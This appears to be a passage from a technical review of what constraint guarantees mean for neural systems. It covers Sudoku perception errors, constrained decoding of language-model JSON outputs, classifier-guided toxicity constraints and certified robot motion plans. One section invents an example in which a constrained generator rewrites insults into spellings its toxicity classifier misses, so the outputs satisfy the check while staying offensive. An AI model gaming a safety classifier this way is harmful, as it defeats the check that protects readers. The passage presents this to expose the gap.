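NeurASP, a system from 2020, uses a neural network only to read the digits from images and leaves the rules entirely to a conventional solver. Kong and colleagues report that it satisfies the constraints 100 percent of the time "given perceived inputs", meaning that the finished grid is a valid solution for the digits as the network read them. In the notation used so far, e is the printed puzzle and ê is the list of digits the solver received, so the 100 percent applies to C(ê).

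A four-by-four Sudoku with two-by-two boxes and the digits 1 to 4 shows the difference. The camera misreads the 1 in the top left corner as a 4 but reads every other digit correctly.

| Row | Printed puzzle | Correct solution | Solution after the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 · · 3 | 1 2 4 3 | 4 2 1 3 |
| 2 | · 3 · 2 | 4 3 1 2 | 1 3 4 2 |
| 3 | · 1 3 · | 2 1 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 |
| 4 | · · · · | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 |

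Both grids obey every rule, and each is the only solution for its given digits, so the solver made no mistake with the digits it received. A complete checker also approves the wrong grid, because the grid has the 4 that the checker requires in the corner. Someone has to compare the grid with the printed page to find the error, just as someone has to look at the room to find an obstacle that a robot's sensor missed.

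The solver would have detected other misreadings. If the camera had read the corner as a 3, the first row would have contained two 3s. If it had read a 2, the puzzle would have had no solution, because the third row needs a 2 in its first or last cell and both of those columns would already have contained one. The given digits are partly redundant, so many reading errors lead to a contradiction that the solver can report.

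Even if a network reads each digit correctly 99.5 percent of the time, it misreads at least one digit on 16.5 percent of boards with 36 given digits, assuming the errors are independent. All of the answers could still satisfy the constraints for the digits as the network read them.

Konathala and colleagues measured this gap in another task, where a program reads 256 handwritten digits and gives their sum. With Casper, the sum always matched the digits the program had read, but it was correct in only 10.3 percent of cases, even though the program read 98.5 percent of the digits correctly.

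In the Sudoku experiment, the system could recover from misread digits. The network that blanks out doubtful cells can also remove a given digit, and the remaining digits are often enough to determine the board. The system corrected 94.2 percent of the reading errors this way. Such corrections rely on the board having more given digits than it needs, and a board with 17 has far fewer to spare than one with 36.

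## Language models restricted to a required format

Language models write text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The program that runs the model can rule out every token that would break a required format, much as Casper rules out digits already in a Sudoku row. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer this feature, and developers use it when another program has to read the model's answer. It almost guarantees the format, but the values in the answer can still be wrong or out of date.

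### Removing forbidden tokens

Suppose an airline's assistant turns customers' messages into booking requests. The booking program reads JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, and expects two fields:

`{"flight": "XY410", "seats": 2}`

The developer describes this format in a JSON schema. Here the schema requires a flight number of two capital letters and three digits and a whole number of seats from 1 to 9, and it allows no other fields.

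OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure, called constrained decoding. A program first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which texts are valid. After each token, it uses the grammar to find which tokens could come next in a valid text. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero and draws the next token from those that remain.

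In this example, the customer wants two seats, and the model has written everything up to the colon after "seats". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark (to write "two") | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | yes | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | yes | 0.10 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.50, and dividing by this total makes them add up to 1 again:

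p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all allowed tokens u).

The grammar also prevents the model from stopping before the closing brace. If the grammar expresses the schema exactly, every finished output therefore meets the schema, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Promises and exceptions

When OpenAI introduced the feature in August 2024, it reported that the new model scored 100 percent on its own tests with complex schemas. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored less than 40 percent. Training the new model to follow schemas brought it to 93 percent, and constrained decoding raised that to 100 percent. OpenAI did not give the number of tests, but the masking supports the result more strongly than a count of successes would.

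The promise in 2026 is much the same. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, says the model will "always" follow the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises output that is "always valid", but later qualifies this with "in most cases". Both companies list exceptions.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses an unsafe request | Output may break the schema, with a refusal notice | Output may break the schema, with a refusal notice |
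| The output reaches its length limit | Output may be incomplete, with a notice | Output may be incomplete, with a notice |
| The schema limits a number, for example to 1–9 | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| The schema is recursive, for example comments that contain replies | Supported | Not supported |

Providers therefore handle the limit of nine seats differently. OpenAI can enforce it during generation. Anthropic's service rejects a schema with such a limit, but most of the helper functions in its libraries remove the limit and mention it in the field's description instead. The model may then exceed the limit and output 12. Some helpers check the finished answer against the original schema, which catches the error, but the developer must decide how to handle it.

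One of Anthropic's exceptions is that the model may change the capitalization, without any warning, when a field must contain one of several fixed options. For example, the model could return "Premium Economy" when the schema allows "Premium economy", and a booking program that looks for an exact match would not find this fare. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare such values.

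A customer may also send a message unrelated to booking, such as "Where is my suitcase?" The schema still requires a flight number and at least one seat. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values in such cases and suggests telling it to return empty ones. This instruction would not help with the airline's schema, because an empty flight number violates the pattern. The developer has to add an option for "no booking".

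Forced answers can also affect test scores. In *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, a constrained model always returns one of the three permitted labels, which implies a minimum accuracy of about 33 percent, the same as random guessing. An unconstrained model can give the right verdict in the wrong format and get no credit.

### Accepted schemas and compliant outputs

A provider can reach 100 percent compliance by rejecting every schema it cannot enforce. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore measured acceptance and compliance separately in *JSONSchemaBench*. They collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and asked for one output per schema. The table shows their results for simple function calls and for a set of large schemas from GitHub. "Compliant" is the percentage of accepted schemas for which the output was valid.

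| Engine | Function calls, accepted | Function calls, compliant | Large schemas, accepted | Large schemas, compliant | Large schemas, valid output overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 9% |

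OpenAI's engine accepted only 9 percent of the large schemas, though its compliance score on those was perfect. A small Llama model without constraints produced valid output for 13 percent of the large schemas. These figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI's engine ran with its own, larger model, while the other engines used the small Llama model. The perfect score is also based on only about 110 schemas. If it was not rounded up, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 2.7 percent.

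An engine's low compliance rate can result from timeouts rather than invalid text. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another 40 to generate the output, and they counted a timeout as a failure. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts, which a program can at least detect.

An engine can also accept a schema but enforce only part of it, for example by checking that the number of seats is whole while ignoring the limit of nine. Geng and colleagues call such an engine under-constrained. They tested for this with an official collection of test cases in 45 categories, each covering a feature of JSON Schema. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories but allowed invalid output in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and allowed invalid output in just one. XGrammar's higher acceptance rate therefore came partly from accepting schemas it did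 not fully enforce, which left the model to satisfy the remaining constraints.

These figures date from January 2025, and later tests also found schemas that providers rejected. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested models on extracting data from documents such as résumés and company reports. With the résumé schema in the prompt, 26 of 42 outputs were valid. With the providers' structured-output modes, there were no valid outputs because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected the schema. A 369-field schema for company reports produced no valid output with either approach.

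Developers can predict some of these rejections from current limits. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields in total, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and it stops compiling any schema after 180 seconds.

A dataset can also reach perfect compliance through selection. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) published records from software that extracts data from web pages. For one part of the dataset, they had GPT-5-nano generate new answers and discarded every answer that failed validation, which they note is why compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent.

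### Valid JSON with wrong values

In the same dataset, GPT-5-nano's answers had mostly the same fields as the originals, but 74.4 percent of the values in shared fields had changed. Some of these differences may be only in wording, but a format check could not show which of two valid answers was right.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured the accuracy of the values directly. Nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best model's values were correct 83.0 percent of the time when the source was text, 67.2 percent when it was an image and 23.7 percent when it was audio. If each value independently has an 83 percent chance of being correct, a ten-field form will be entirely correct only 16 percent of the time.

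Wrong values in valid JSON can be harder to notice than broken JSON. A booking program will stop with an error if a bracket is missing, but it will book three seats for a customer who asked for two.

### How masking changes the answer

Masking can also make a wrong value more likely. Geng and colleagues describe a model that would answer an arithmetic problem with "89,000", but the required format does not allow commas. The model then has to continue from "89" in a way it rarely would otherwise, and it may write "890000".

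The mask considers only whether a token can begin a valid continuation. It ignores how probable that continuation is. Suppose a field for the destination allows only "Paris Orly" and "Lyon", and the model would choose freely as follows:

| Destination | Free choice | Discard invalid answers and retry | Mask each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Charles de Gaulle | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Paris Orly | 4% | 17% | 80% |
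| Lyon | 20% | 83% | 20% |

With masking, the model starts with "Paris" 80 percent of the time, because "Paris" can begin a valid answer. The mask then removes "Charles de Gaulle", leaving only "Orly", so the model answers "Paris Orly" 80 percent of the time. Generating whole answers and discarding the invalid ones keeps the original ratio of 4 to 20 between the two valid destinations.

Masking gives the more useful result if the customer wants to go to Paris and doesn't mind which airport. If the customer insists on Charles de Gaulle, both methods fail, and the assistant should say that the airline does not fly there. In other tasks, masking may push the model towards an answer to which it assigned a very low probability.

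Studies have found conflicting effects of a required format on output quality. Geng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three short reasoning tasks, with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer.

| Task | No constraints | Range with four constrained engines |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 50.7% | 51.2–54.0% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 52.6% | 52.6–55.9% |
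| School arithmetic | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |

None of the engines did worse than the model without constraints, although one only matched it on the object task. Earlier experiments by Tam and colleagues had found that constraints reduced quality. Will Kurt, who works on constrained decoding, attributed that reduction to poor prompts and schemas.

But newer models have also shown evidence of a loss. *SO-Bench* (2025) compared the structured-output services with ordinary prompts on about 1,200 tasks whose schemas both OpenAI and Google supported. For GPT-4o, the service slightly improved compliance but tended to make the values less accurate. For the GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini models, ordinary prompts generally gave better results. In *ExtractBench*, accuracy sometimes fell even when the provider accepted the schema.

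The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Geng and colleagues studied short answers from a small model, while the other two benchmarks tested commercial models on filling in more complex forms. A commercial service may also do more than apply a mask. Anthropic, for example, adds its own format instructions to the prompt. The differences found in those benchmarks therefore cannot be attributed to masking alone.

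The order of the fields may also matter, because a model that has to write its answer before its explanation cannot use the explanation to work out the answer. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, but Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation will come after a required answer even if the schema lists the explanation first.

### A booking for a cancelled flight

Suppose the customer asks for two seats on the morning flight, and the assistant looks up the flight in a timetable it received at midnight. The assistant returns the request shown earlier, with flight XY410 and two seats. The format is correct, both values match what the customer asked for, and the flight is in the timetable, but the airline cancelled the flight at half past eight.

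In the notation used so far, e is the airline's current flight schedule, and ê consists of the schema and the midnight timetable. The request is feasible for ê but not for e. Different checks would need different data:

| Question | Data needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the request in the right format, with 1 to 9 seats? | Schema |
| Does it match what the customer asked for? | Conversation |
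| Does the airline normally operate this flight? | Timetable |
| Is the flight still operating today? | Live data |
| Are two seats still free? | Live data |
| Is the quoted price still valid? | Live data |

For each request, the developer could build a new schema that lists only the flights currently on sale. Constrained decoding would then prevent the model from naming a flight that was already cancelled. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 fixed options in a schema, which is enough for many routes. But each new list requires a new grammar, and OpenAI estimated in 2024 that building one took under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. The model could name a flight cancelled during that time, because it would still be on the list.

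Checking availability with the airline's system just before booking makes a failed booking less likely, but another customer could still take the last two seats between the check and the booking. The booking system therefore has to check availability and reserve the seats in a single operation, and the assistant needs a way to handle a refusal. Even then, the airline may cancel the flight after the customer has paid.

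### When a classifier defines the constraint

A grammar can describe the format of a flight number, but nobody knows how to write one for all inoffensive texts. In *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) used a learned classifier instead. They report that their method, CDD, had no violations at any of three toxicity thresholds.

CDD uses a diffusion model for text, which works on all the words at once. At each position, the model holds a probability for every possible token. After a step, CDD projects these probabilities so that the most probable text meets the constraint. Unlike the projection for robot paths, this one measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

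D(p‖q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ).

Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "man" a probability of 0.4. Changing these to 0.49 and 0.51 is enough to make "man" the chosen word, at a divergence of about 0.02. Changing them to 0.1 and 0.9 would produce the same text at a divergence of about 0.75, so the projection makes the smaller change.

The constraint is g(x) ≤ τ, where g(x) is the toxicity score of text x and τ is the threshold. CDD finds a text that meets this constraint using the augmented Lagrangian method, which was also used to plan paths for several robots. To compute g, the team trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a public collection of comments labelled as toxic or harmless.

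Several models then continued 1,000 openings chosen for their toxicity. In the table, perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower is usually better. A separate model graded coherence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Mean perplexity | Coherence | Score above 0.25 | Score above 0.50 | Score above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.8 | 42.7 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
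| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.7 | 57.1 | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion model without constraints | 46.7 | 20.0 | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| CDD, τ = 0.25 | 61.6 | 20.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The constrained diffusion model's text was about as coherent as the unconstrained model's, but its perplexity was almost a third higher. Both models wrote much less coherent text than GPT-2, which is far weaker than the commercial models of 2026.

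Cardei and colleagues describe the threshold as "based on a surrogate model", the GPT-Neo classifier that also guided generation. They name no second toxicity scorer in the results or experimental setup. Zero violations therefore means that all 1,000 texts received a low enough score from this classifier. For openings of the same kind, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of scores above the threshold is 0.30 percent. The rate at which people would find the texts offensive could be much higher.

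A classifier's mistakes can be more common in the output when it guides generation than when it is used as a filter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 300 are toxic, and the classifier passes all the harmless texts but misses 5 percent of the toxic ones. A filter would then let through 715 texts, of which 15, or 2.1 percent, would be toxic.

A projection changes the other 285 texts instead of discarding them. If it makes a third of them pass by replacing an insult with a spelling the classifier doesn't recognize, 95 more toxic texts remain. That brings the total to 110 out of 1,000, or 11 percent, even though every text satisfies the constraint. The projection cannot distinguish such a change from a rewrite that makes the text harmless, because both lower g. These numbers are invented, and the experiment does not show how often CDD gets toxic texts past the classifier this way.

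Another of the team's tasks required a sentence to have a given word in a given position, such as "mankind" third from the end. CDD again had no violations, while the unconstrained diffusion model failed 97.5 percent of the time. This result is easier to interpret because a program can count the words exactly.

The team's experiment with molecules lies between these cases. The molecules had to be easy to make in a laboratory, according to a score from the chemistry program RDKit. CDD needs a smooth function, so the team trained a network to imitate this score and used the network to guide generation. An external program then assessed the finished molecules and found no violations at any of four thresholds. This is better evidence than the toxicity result because the assessment could reveal errors in the network.

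However, the percentages count only valid molecules. At the strictest threshold, CDD produced 353 valid molecules, compared with 895 for the unconstrained diffusion model. The score also only estimates how hard a molecule is to make, and the experiment did not include making any.

A comparable test for toxicity would use a second classifier trained on different data and ask people to rate a sample of the texts. If the raters found nothing toxic in 300 randomly chosen texts, the upper bound on the share of texts they would call toxic would be about 1 percent. Raters often disagree about what is offensive, so the researchers would first have to decide how many raters must object for a text to count as toxic.

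## Certificates for robot plans when the dynamics are uncertain

Suppose a delivery robot has to turn from a corridor into a doorway. Its planned path has a right-angled corner, where the robot would be 15 cm from the door frame, so the plan meets every distance constraint. But at its normal speed, the robot's minimum turning radius is 50 cm. Its tightest curve passes 21 cm inside the corner, so it hits the frame.

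A planner can avoid this if it has a model of the robot's dynamics, meaning how its position and speed respond to commands. The model may still be wrong. In *DDAT*, Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025) corrected a diffusion model's plans so that they obeyed a simulator's equations of motion. A four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2, then carried out the planned commands for ten seconds without feedback. It had to walk 3 metres inside a corridor 1 metre wide, and it succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 10 of 30 for an uncorrected diffusion model. In the other seven trials it left the corridor five times and fell twice, although the plans were feasible in the simulator. The 30 trials covered only three plans, each run ten times.

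Three recent methods certify plans in different ways. SaGe-MP computes every state that a controlled robot can reach. Certified guidance proves that every path a generator produces meets a specification. Conformal tightening measures how far a robot strays from its predicted path and plans with a margin of that size.

### Computing every state the robot can reach

A generator of robot plans may have millions of parameters, while verifiers can handle controllers of only a few hundred neurons. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, therefore do not verify the generator. Their method, SaGe-MP, treats each plan as a fixed list of points and verifies a much smaller network that steers the robot along it:

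1. The generator proposes a plan. A program discards it if the plan itself hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. A small network, the tracking controller, compares the robot's current state (its position, direction and speeds) with the next few points of the plan and outputs a command.
3. The program chains the controller and the equations of motion together for all 100 time steps. A verifier like those for power-grid networks then computes a box for each time step that contains every state the robot could be in.
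4. If every box is clear of obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the program stores the plan in a library.
5. In use, the generator proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

Computing these boxes is called reachability analysis. In a one-dimensional example, the controller halves the robot's deviation from the plan at each step, and slipping wheels then add up to 2 cm in either direction. If the deviation is at most r before a step, it is at most

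0.5 · r + 2 cm

after it. A robot that starts within 10 cm of the plan is within 7 cm after one step, 5.5 cm after two and 4.75 cm after three, and the bound keeps falling towards 4 cm. Without the controller, the slips could add up to a deviation of 210 cm after 100 steps.

If the plan passes 6 cm from a pillar at the tenth step, the robot is proven safe there. But on a wet floor the wheels might slip by up to 5 cm per step. The deviation from the plan can then stay at 10 cm, and the robot may hit the pillar even though the proof is correct.

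Nath and colleagues prove safety for every starting state in a given box and every sequence of disturbances within given bounds. They tested the method in simulation on a ground robot and four-rotor drones. In some tests, a network trained on recorded motion replaced the known equations.

| System | Starting position within | Disturbance bound | Time to compute the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, known dynamics | ±1.5 | 0.05 on position | 101 s |
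| Ground robot, learned dynamics | ±1.5 | 0.05 on position | 52 s |
| Quadcopter in two dimensions, known dynamics | ±0.15 | 0.25 on speeds | 123 s |
| Quadcopter in two dimensions, learned dynamics | ±0.05 | 0.01 on speeds | 60 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions, known dynamics | ±0.1 | 0.1 on speeds | 2,153 s |

The method assumes the disturbance bounds are known. For the two-dimensional quadcopter, the bound with learned dynamics is 25 times smaller than with known dynamics. However, a learned model adds its own error, and a certificate computed with that model applies to the real machine only if the bound also covers this error. Nath and colleagues note that engineers can estimate the bounds from data, but then the worst-case guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

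The proof also covers only the listed time steps, which are 0.1 seconds apart for the ground robot and 0.05 seconds for the quadcopters. As with the multi-robot plans, ruling out collisions between time steps would require a separate margin.

As with the power-grid networks, the verifier's bounds are looser for larger networks, so the controller has to be small. When the team verified a planner of about 750 neurons directly, the boxes grew without limit even though the simulated robot stayed near its path. Most of the controllers in their tests have two layers of eight neurons.

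Reachability analysis can reveal dangers that random tests rarely find. In one quadcopter scenario, a million simulations produced seven collisions. At that rate, a test of 1,000 flights would have a 99.3 percent chance of finding none. The computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the program would have rejected the plan at once. Because the boxes are too large, an overlap does not prove that a collision is possible, and the method also rejects some safe plans.

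SaGe-MP's safety rate was perfect partly because of this rejection. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model, 78.5 percent were safe when the quadcopter executed them directly and 94.4 percent were safe when it used the tracking controller. All the certified plans were safe, but the program had discarded the others. When a ground robot followed plans from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, the controller alone kept it safe in only 16 percent of 50 trials.

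Nath and colleagues also tried the method on a real wheeled robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model, received a photograph of the scene and proposed waypoints. In one task the robot had to avoid all food and drink, and in the other it had to drive over a burger and avoid everything else. The robot stayed inside the computed boxes in both tasks. They do not report the number of runs, so the result shows that the method can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

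The controller had trained only on plans from another kind of generator, but this did not weaken the guarantee because the verifier checks each plan separately. A change in the robot's dynamics, such as from a heavier load or worn tyres, could make every stored certificate wrong. New obstacles are easier to handle if the robot knows where they are. The boxes depend on the plan and the controller, so a program only has to test them against the new map, which took 0.12 seconds in one experiment.

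### Restricting a generator's random input

SaGe-MP follows stored plans instead of the generator's latest one. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) changes the generator so that everything it produces meets the specification.

A generator turns random numbers into a path, and if no further randomness enters, those numbers determine the path. Giacomarra and colleagues therefore look for ranges of random numbers that always lead to acceptable paths and draw only from those ranges.

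Suppose a generator draws one number z from the standard bell curve, and its path hits a pillar whenever z lies between −1 and 1. Its path is then safe 31.7 percent of the time. A verifier proves that every z from 1.2 to 1.8 and every z from −1.5 to −1.1 gives a safe path. These ranges have probabilities of 7.9 and 6.9 percent, so a new generator restricted to them draws from the first 53 percent of the time and from the second 47 percent. All its paths are safe, and any two of the remaining values of z keep their relative probability. But the new generator omits more than half of the original's safe paths, including all those with z above 1.8.

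The program finds such regions by starting from random inputs and adjusting them to increase the margin by which the path meets the specification. It then puts a small box around each adjusted input and uses the verifier to try to prove that every point in the box gives an acceptable path. If the proof succeeds, the program enlarges the box and tries again, until a proof fails. The team wrote the specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as "always stay on the road" or "eventually reach the goal".

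They tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into an output in a single pass, and diffusion models. The table gives the share of GAN paths that met the specification. Guidance means adjusting each random input to improve its path, without proving that the path meets the specification.

| Task | Original GAN | Guidance | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 8% | 100% | 100% |
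| Left turn at a crossroads | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Route around obstacles | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Drone flight over a city | 47% | 99% | 100% |

In the obstacle task, all the training paths met the specification, yet 89 percent of the original GAN's paths did not.

One verification took about two minutes for a GAN and two hours for a diffusion model. The program needs at least one verification for each box and another each time it enlarges a box. To keep the diffusion models verifiable, the team limited them to six denoising steps and shorter paths. They could not run the drone task with a diffusion model.

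It is simpler to generate paths with the original GAN and discard those that fail a check. On average, this took 3 seconds for 200 acceptable paths, compared with half a second for the certified GAN. With up to 20 boxes, verification takes at least 40 minutes unless the program processes them in parallel. The certified GAN saves 2.5 seconds per 200 paths, so it would have to produce 192,000 paths to make up for 40 minutes of verification. The certificate also holds for only one starting position, so a robot that starts elsewhere needs a new certificate. For these tasks, checking each path is the better choice unless the robot needs an acceptable path within a strict time limit.

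Checking each path also keeps the full variety of acceptable paths. The maze GAN produces 24 points per path and takes random inputs of matching length. If that means 24 random numbers, a box that lets each range from −0.5 to 0.5 contains about one ten-billionth of the original distribution's probability. Giacomarra and colleagues found that their certified GANs still produced varied paths, but they had to search for several separate boxes.

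Neither the certificate nor the check covers what happens when a robot follows the path. The experiments include no robot and no tracking error. An engineer could enlarge the obstacles in the specification by a proven bound on the robot's deviation from the path, such as the 10 cm in the wheel example, but that bound would have to come from another method.

### Measuring the deviation in calibration runs

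When nobody knows the dynamics well enough to prove a bound on how far a robot will deviate from its plan, engineers can measure the deviation. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) assume the planner has only an approximate model. They plan with this model, run the planned commands on the true system and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual states. They repeat this for many planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal.

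Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a margin. Suppose the largest deviations in three calibration runs were 4, 7 and 9 cm. If a fourth run comes from the same source, its largest deviation is equally likely to hold any of the four ranks from smallest to largest, so it has at least a 3 in 4 chance of staying within 9 cm. With n calibration runs, the chance that a new run's largest deviation is no larger than the kth smallest is at least k/(n + 1).

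To keep the probability of failure at or below α, the program chooses

k = (1 − α) · (n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a target of 5 percent, the formula gives 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest deviation. With the same runs and a target of 0.1 percent, it gives 99.9, which rounds up to 100, but there are only 99 deviations. The program therefore has to set the threshold to infinity, and no plan can pass. A target of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest deviation.

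If the 95th smallest deviation is 12 cm, the planner enlarges every obstacle by 12 cm and shrinks the goal by 12 cm on all sides. With a probability of at least 95 percent, the robot stays within 12 cm of its predicted path at every time step, so it avoids the real obstacles and ends inside the real goal. The argument does not depend on why the model is wrong, which is the method's main advantage over a proof from equations.

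Enlarging the obstacles changes the plans, and the robot may follow the new plans less accurately than those in the calibration runs. The theorem therefore defines the deviation for each problem as the largest one over all command sequences that solve the problem according to the model. Nobody can run them all, so Natraj and colleagues used ten per problem. These may not include the sequence with the largest deviation, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments.

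They ran these experiments in simulation, with 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems for each of two systems: a vehicle that drove 5 to 20 percent slower than its model predicted, and a quadcopter with learned dynamics and random disturbances. For success targets from 30 to 90 percent, the success rate among the returned plans was always above the target. At the 90 percent target, all the quadcopter plans succeeded, compared with about 55 percent when the planner ignored the model's errors. Even if the planner found a plan for all 100 problems, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.95 percent. They did not test the targets of 99 or 99.9 percent that a safety-critical robot might need.

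The margin can be large enough to hinder planning because the robot does not correct its course. A vehicle that is 20 percent too slow falls 3 units behind on a straight path of 15 units, so if it turns at the planned time, it turns 3 units before the planned corner. A margin of 3 units would enlarge the obstacles in the experiments from radii of 1–3 units to 4–6, and shrink the goal's radius from 5 to 2. A tracking controller could keep the deviation much smaller, and the same calibration procedure would still work. When the planner finds no route between the enlarged obstacles, it returns no plan, and the reported success rates exclude these problems.

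Calibration on a real robot also requires running plans that may fail. If the obstacles do not affect how the robot moves, engineers can run the same commands in an empty hall and record the deviations without risking a crash.

### What a 95 percent guarantee can hide

The 95 percent is an average over all the situations in the calibration data. Suppose a robot makes 950 of its 1,000 deliveries on dry floors and 50 over a wet ramp. It strays beyond the threshold on 10 of the dry deliveries and 40 of the wet ones. The overall failure rate is 5 percent, which satisfies the guarantee, but the failure rate on the ramp is 80 percent. Natraj and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply to each task separately.

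More calibration runs with the same mixture would not help, because the threshold would still reflect many dry deliveries and few wet ones. Engineers can instead calibrate the ramp separately. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 runs on the ramp, because with fewer the formula gives a threshold larger than any measured deviation. But separate calibration works only for situations that someone has identified in advance.

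The 95 percent is also an average over calibration sets. A team that happens to collect 99 unusually accurate runs will choose a margin that is too small and use it for every later delivery. If the deviations vary continuously and the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99, the true success rate is below 95 percent for 44 percent of calibration sets, and below 90 percent for about one set in 40. The average is still 95 percent because the other sets give higher success rates.

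A stricter threshold can give the team confidence in the particular calibration set it drew. If the team uses the 98th smallest deviation instead of the 95th, the true success rate is at least 95 percent for 96 percent of calibration sets. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives separate numbers for the success rate and the confidence in the calibration set. Both are at least 99 percent in the paper's simulations.

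Their success rate, however, is measured over positions rather than paths. They train one network to imitate demonstrated movements and a second, called a barrier function, to assign a number to each position. The number must be zero or less at the start and positive inside obstacles, and it must not rise along the robot's motion wherever it is close to zero. If these conditions hold everywhere, the robot can never reach an obstacle. The conformal test draws random positions and shows that the conditions hold for at least 99 percent of them. But a path passes through many positions, and a single one where the conditions fail may invalidate the safety argument, so the test does not imply that 99 percent of paths are safe. They had a Franka robot arm draw several of the learned shapes, and they acknowledge that the method handles only stationary obstacles.

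### When conditions change after calibration

All these guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but data from a robot whose tyres wear down are not, because the larger deviations tend to come last. Nath and colleagues raise this objection to conformal methods and add that data from a robot under feedback control are often not exchangeable.

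A change in how often situations occur is enough to break the guarantee. If a rainy month raises the share of wet deliveries from 5 to 20 percent, the robot in the example above strays beyond its threshold on 16.8 percent of deliveries instead of 5 percent, even though neither the robot nor the ramp has changed.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for such a change by giving more weight to the calibration runs that have become more typical. Here each wet run would count four times as much as before, and each dry run about 0.84 times as much. The method requires engineers to know how the frequencies have changed, and the deviations in each situation must have the same distribution as during calibration. The calibration data must also include some wet runs, because reweighting cannot replace missing data.

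Robust conformal prediction requires a limit on the size of the change, but not its exact form. Suppose engineers know that no event has become more than 3 percentage points more likely than during calibration. They can then calibrate for a 2 percent failure rate and still guarantee a rate of at most 5 percent. With 99 runs, this means using the 98th smallest deviation. If the change could be as large as 5 points, this method cannot guarantee 5 percent. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to planning, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies an adversarially robust version to surroundings that react to the robot. The limit is an assumption that old calibration data alone cannot confirm.

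Adaptive methods do not need to know the change in advance, but they must observe the deviation after each run. For a 5 percent target, a program could raise the threshold by 9.5 cm whenever the robot strays beyond it and lower it by 0.5 cm otherwise. One increase then cancels 19 decreases, so the threshold settles only if the robot exceeds it once in 20 runs. Over T runs, the difference between the actual failure rate and 5 percent is

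(final threshold − first threshold) / (10 cm · T).

If the threshold ends within 1 metre of where it began, the failure rate over 1,000 runs is within 1 percentage point of the target, however the floor changed. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses a more complex update of this kind for robots in crowds and bounds the long-run failure rate under stated conditions.

A long-run rate is little guide to the next run. All 50 failures in 1,000 runs could occur in the first wet week, before the threshold has adjusted. If even one serious collision is unacceptable, a guarantee on the long-run rate is weaker than the original 95 percent guarantee, although it requires less knowledge.

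### Comparing the three methods

| | SaGe-MP | Certified guidance | Conformal tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | Executed motion at each time step | Generated path | Executed motion at each time step |
| Main assumption | Correct dynamics and disturbance bounds | Correct specification and starting position | New problems exchangeable with calibration problems |
| Strength | Every start and disturbance in the stated range | Every path the generator can produce | A chosen probability, averaged over problems and calibration sets |
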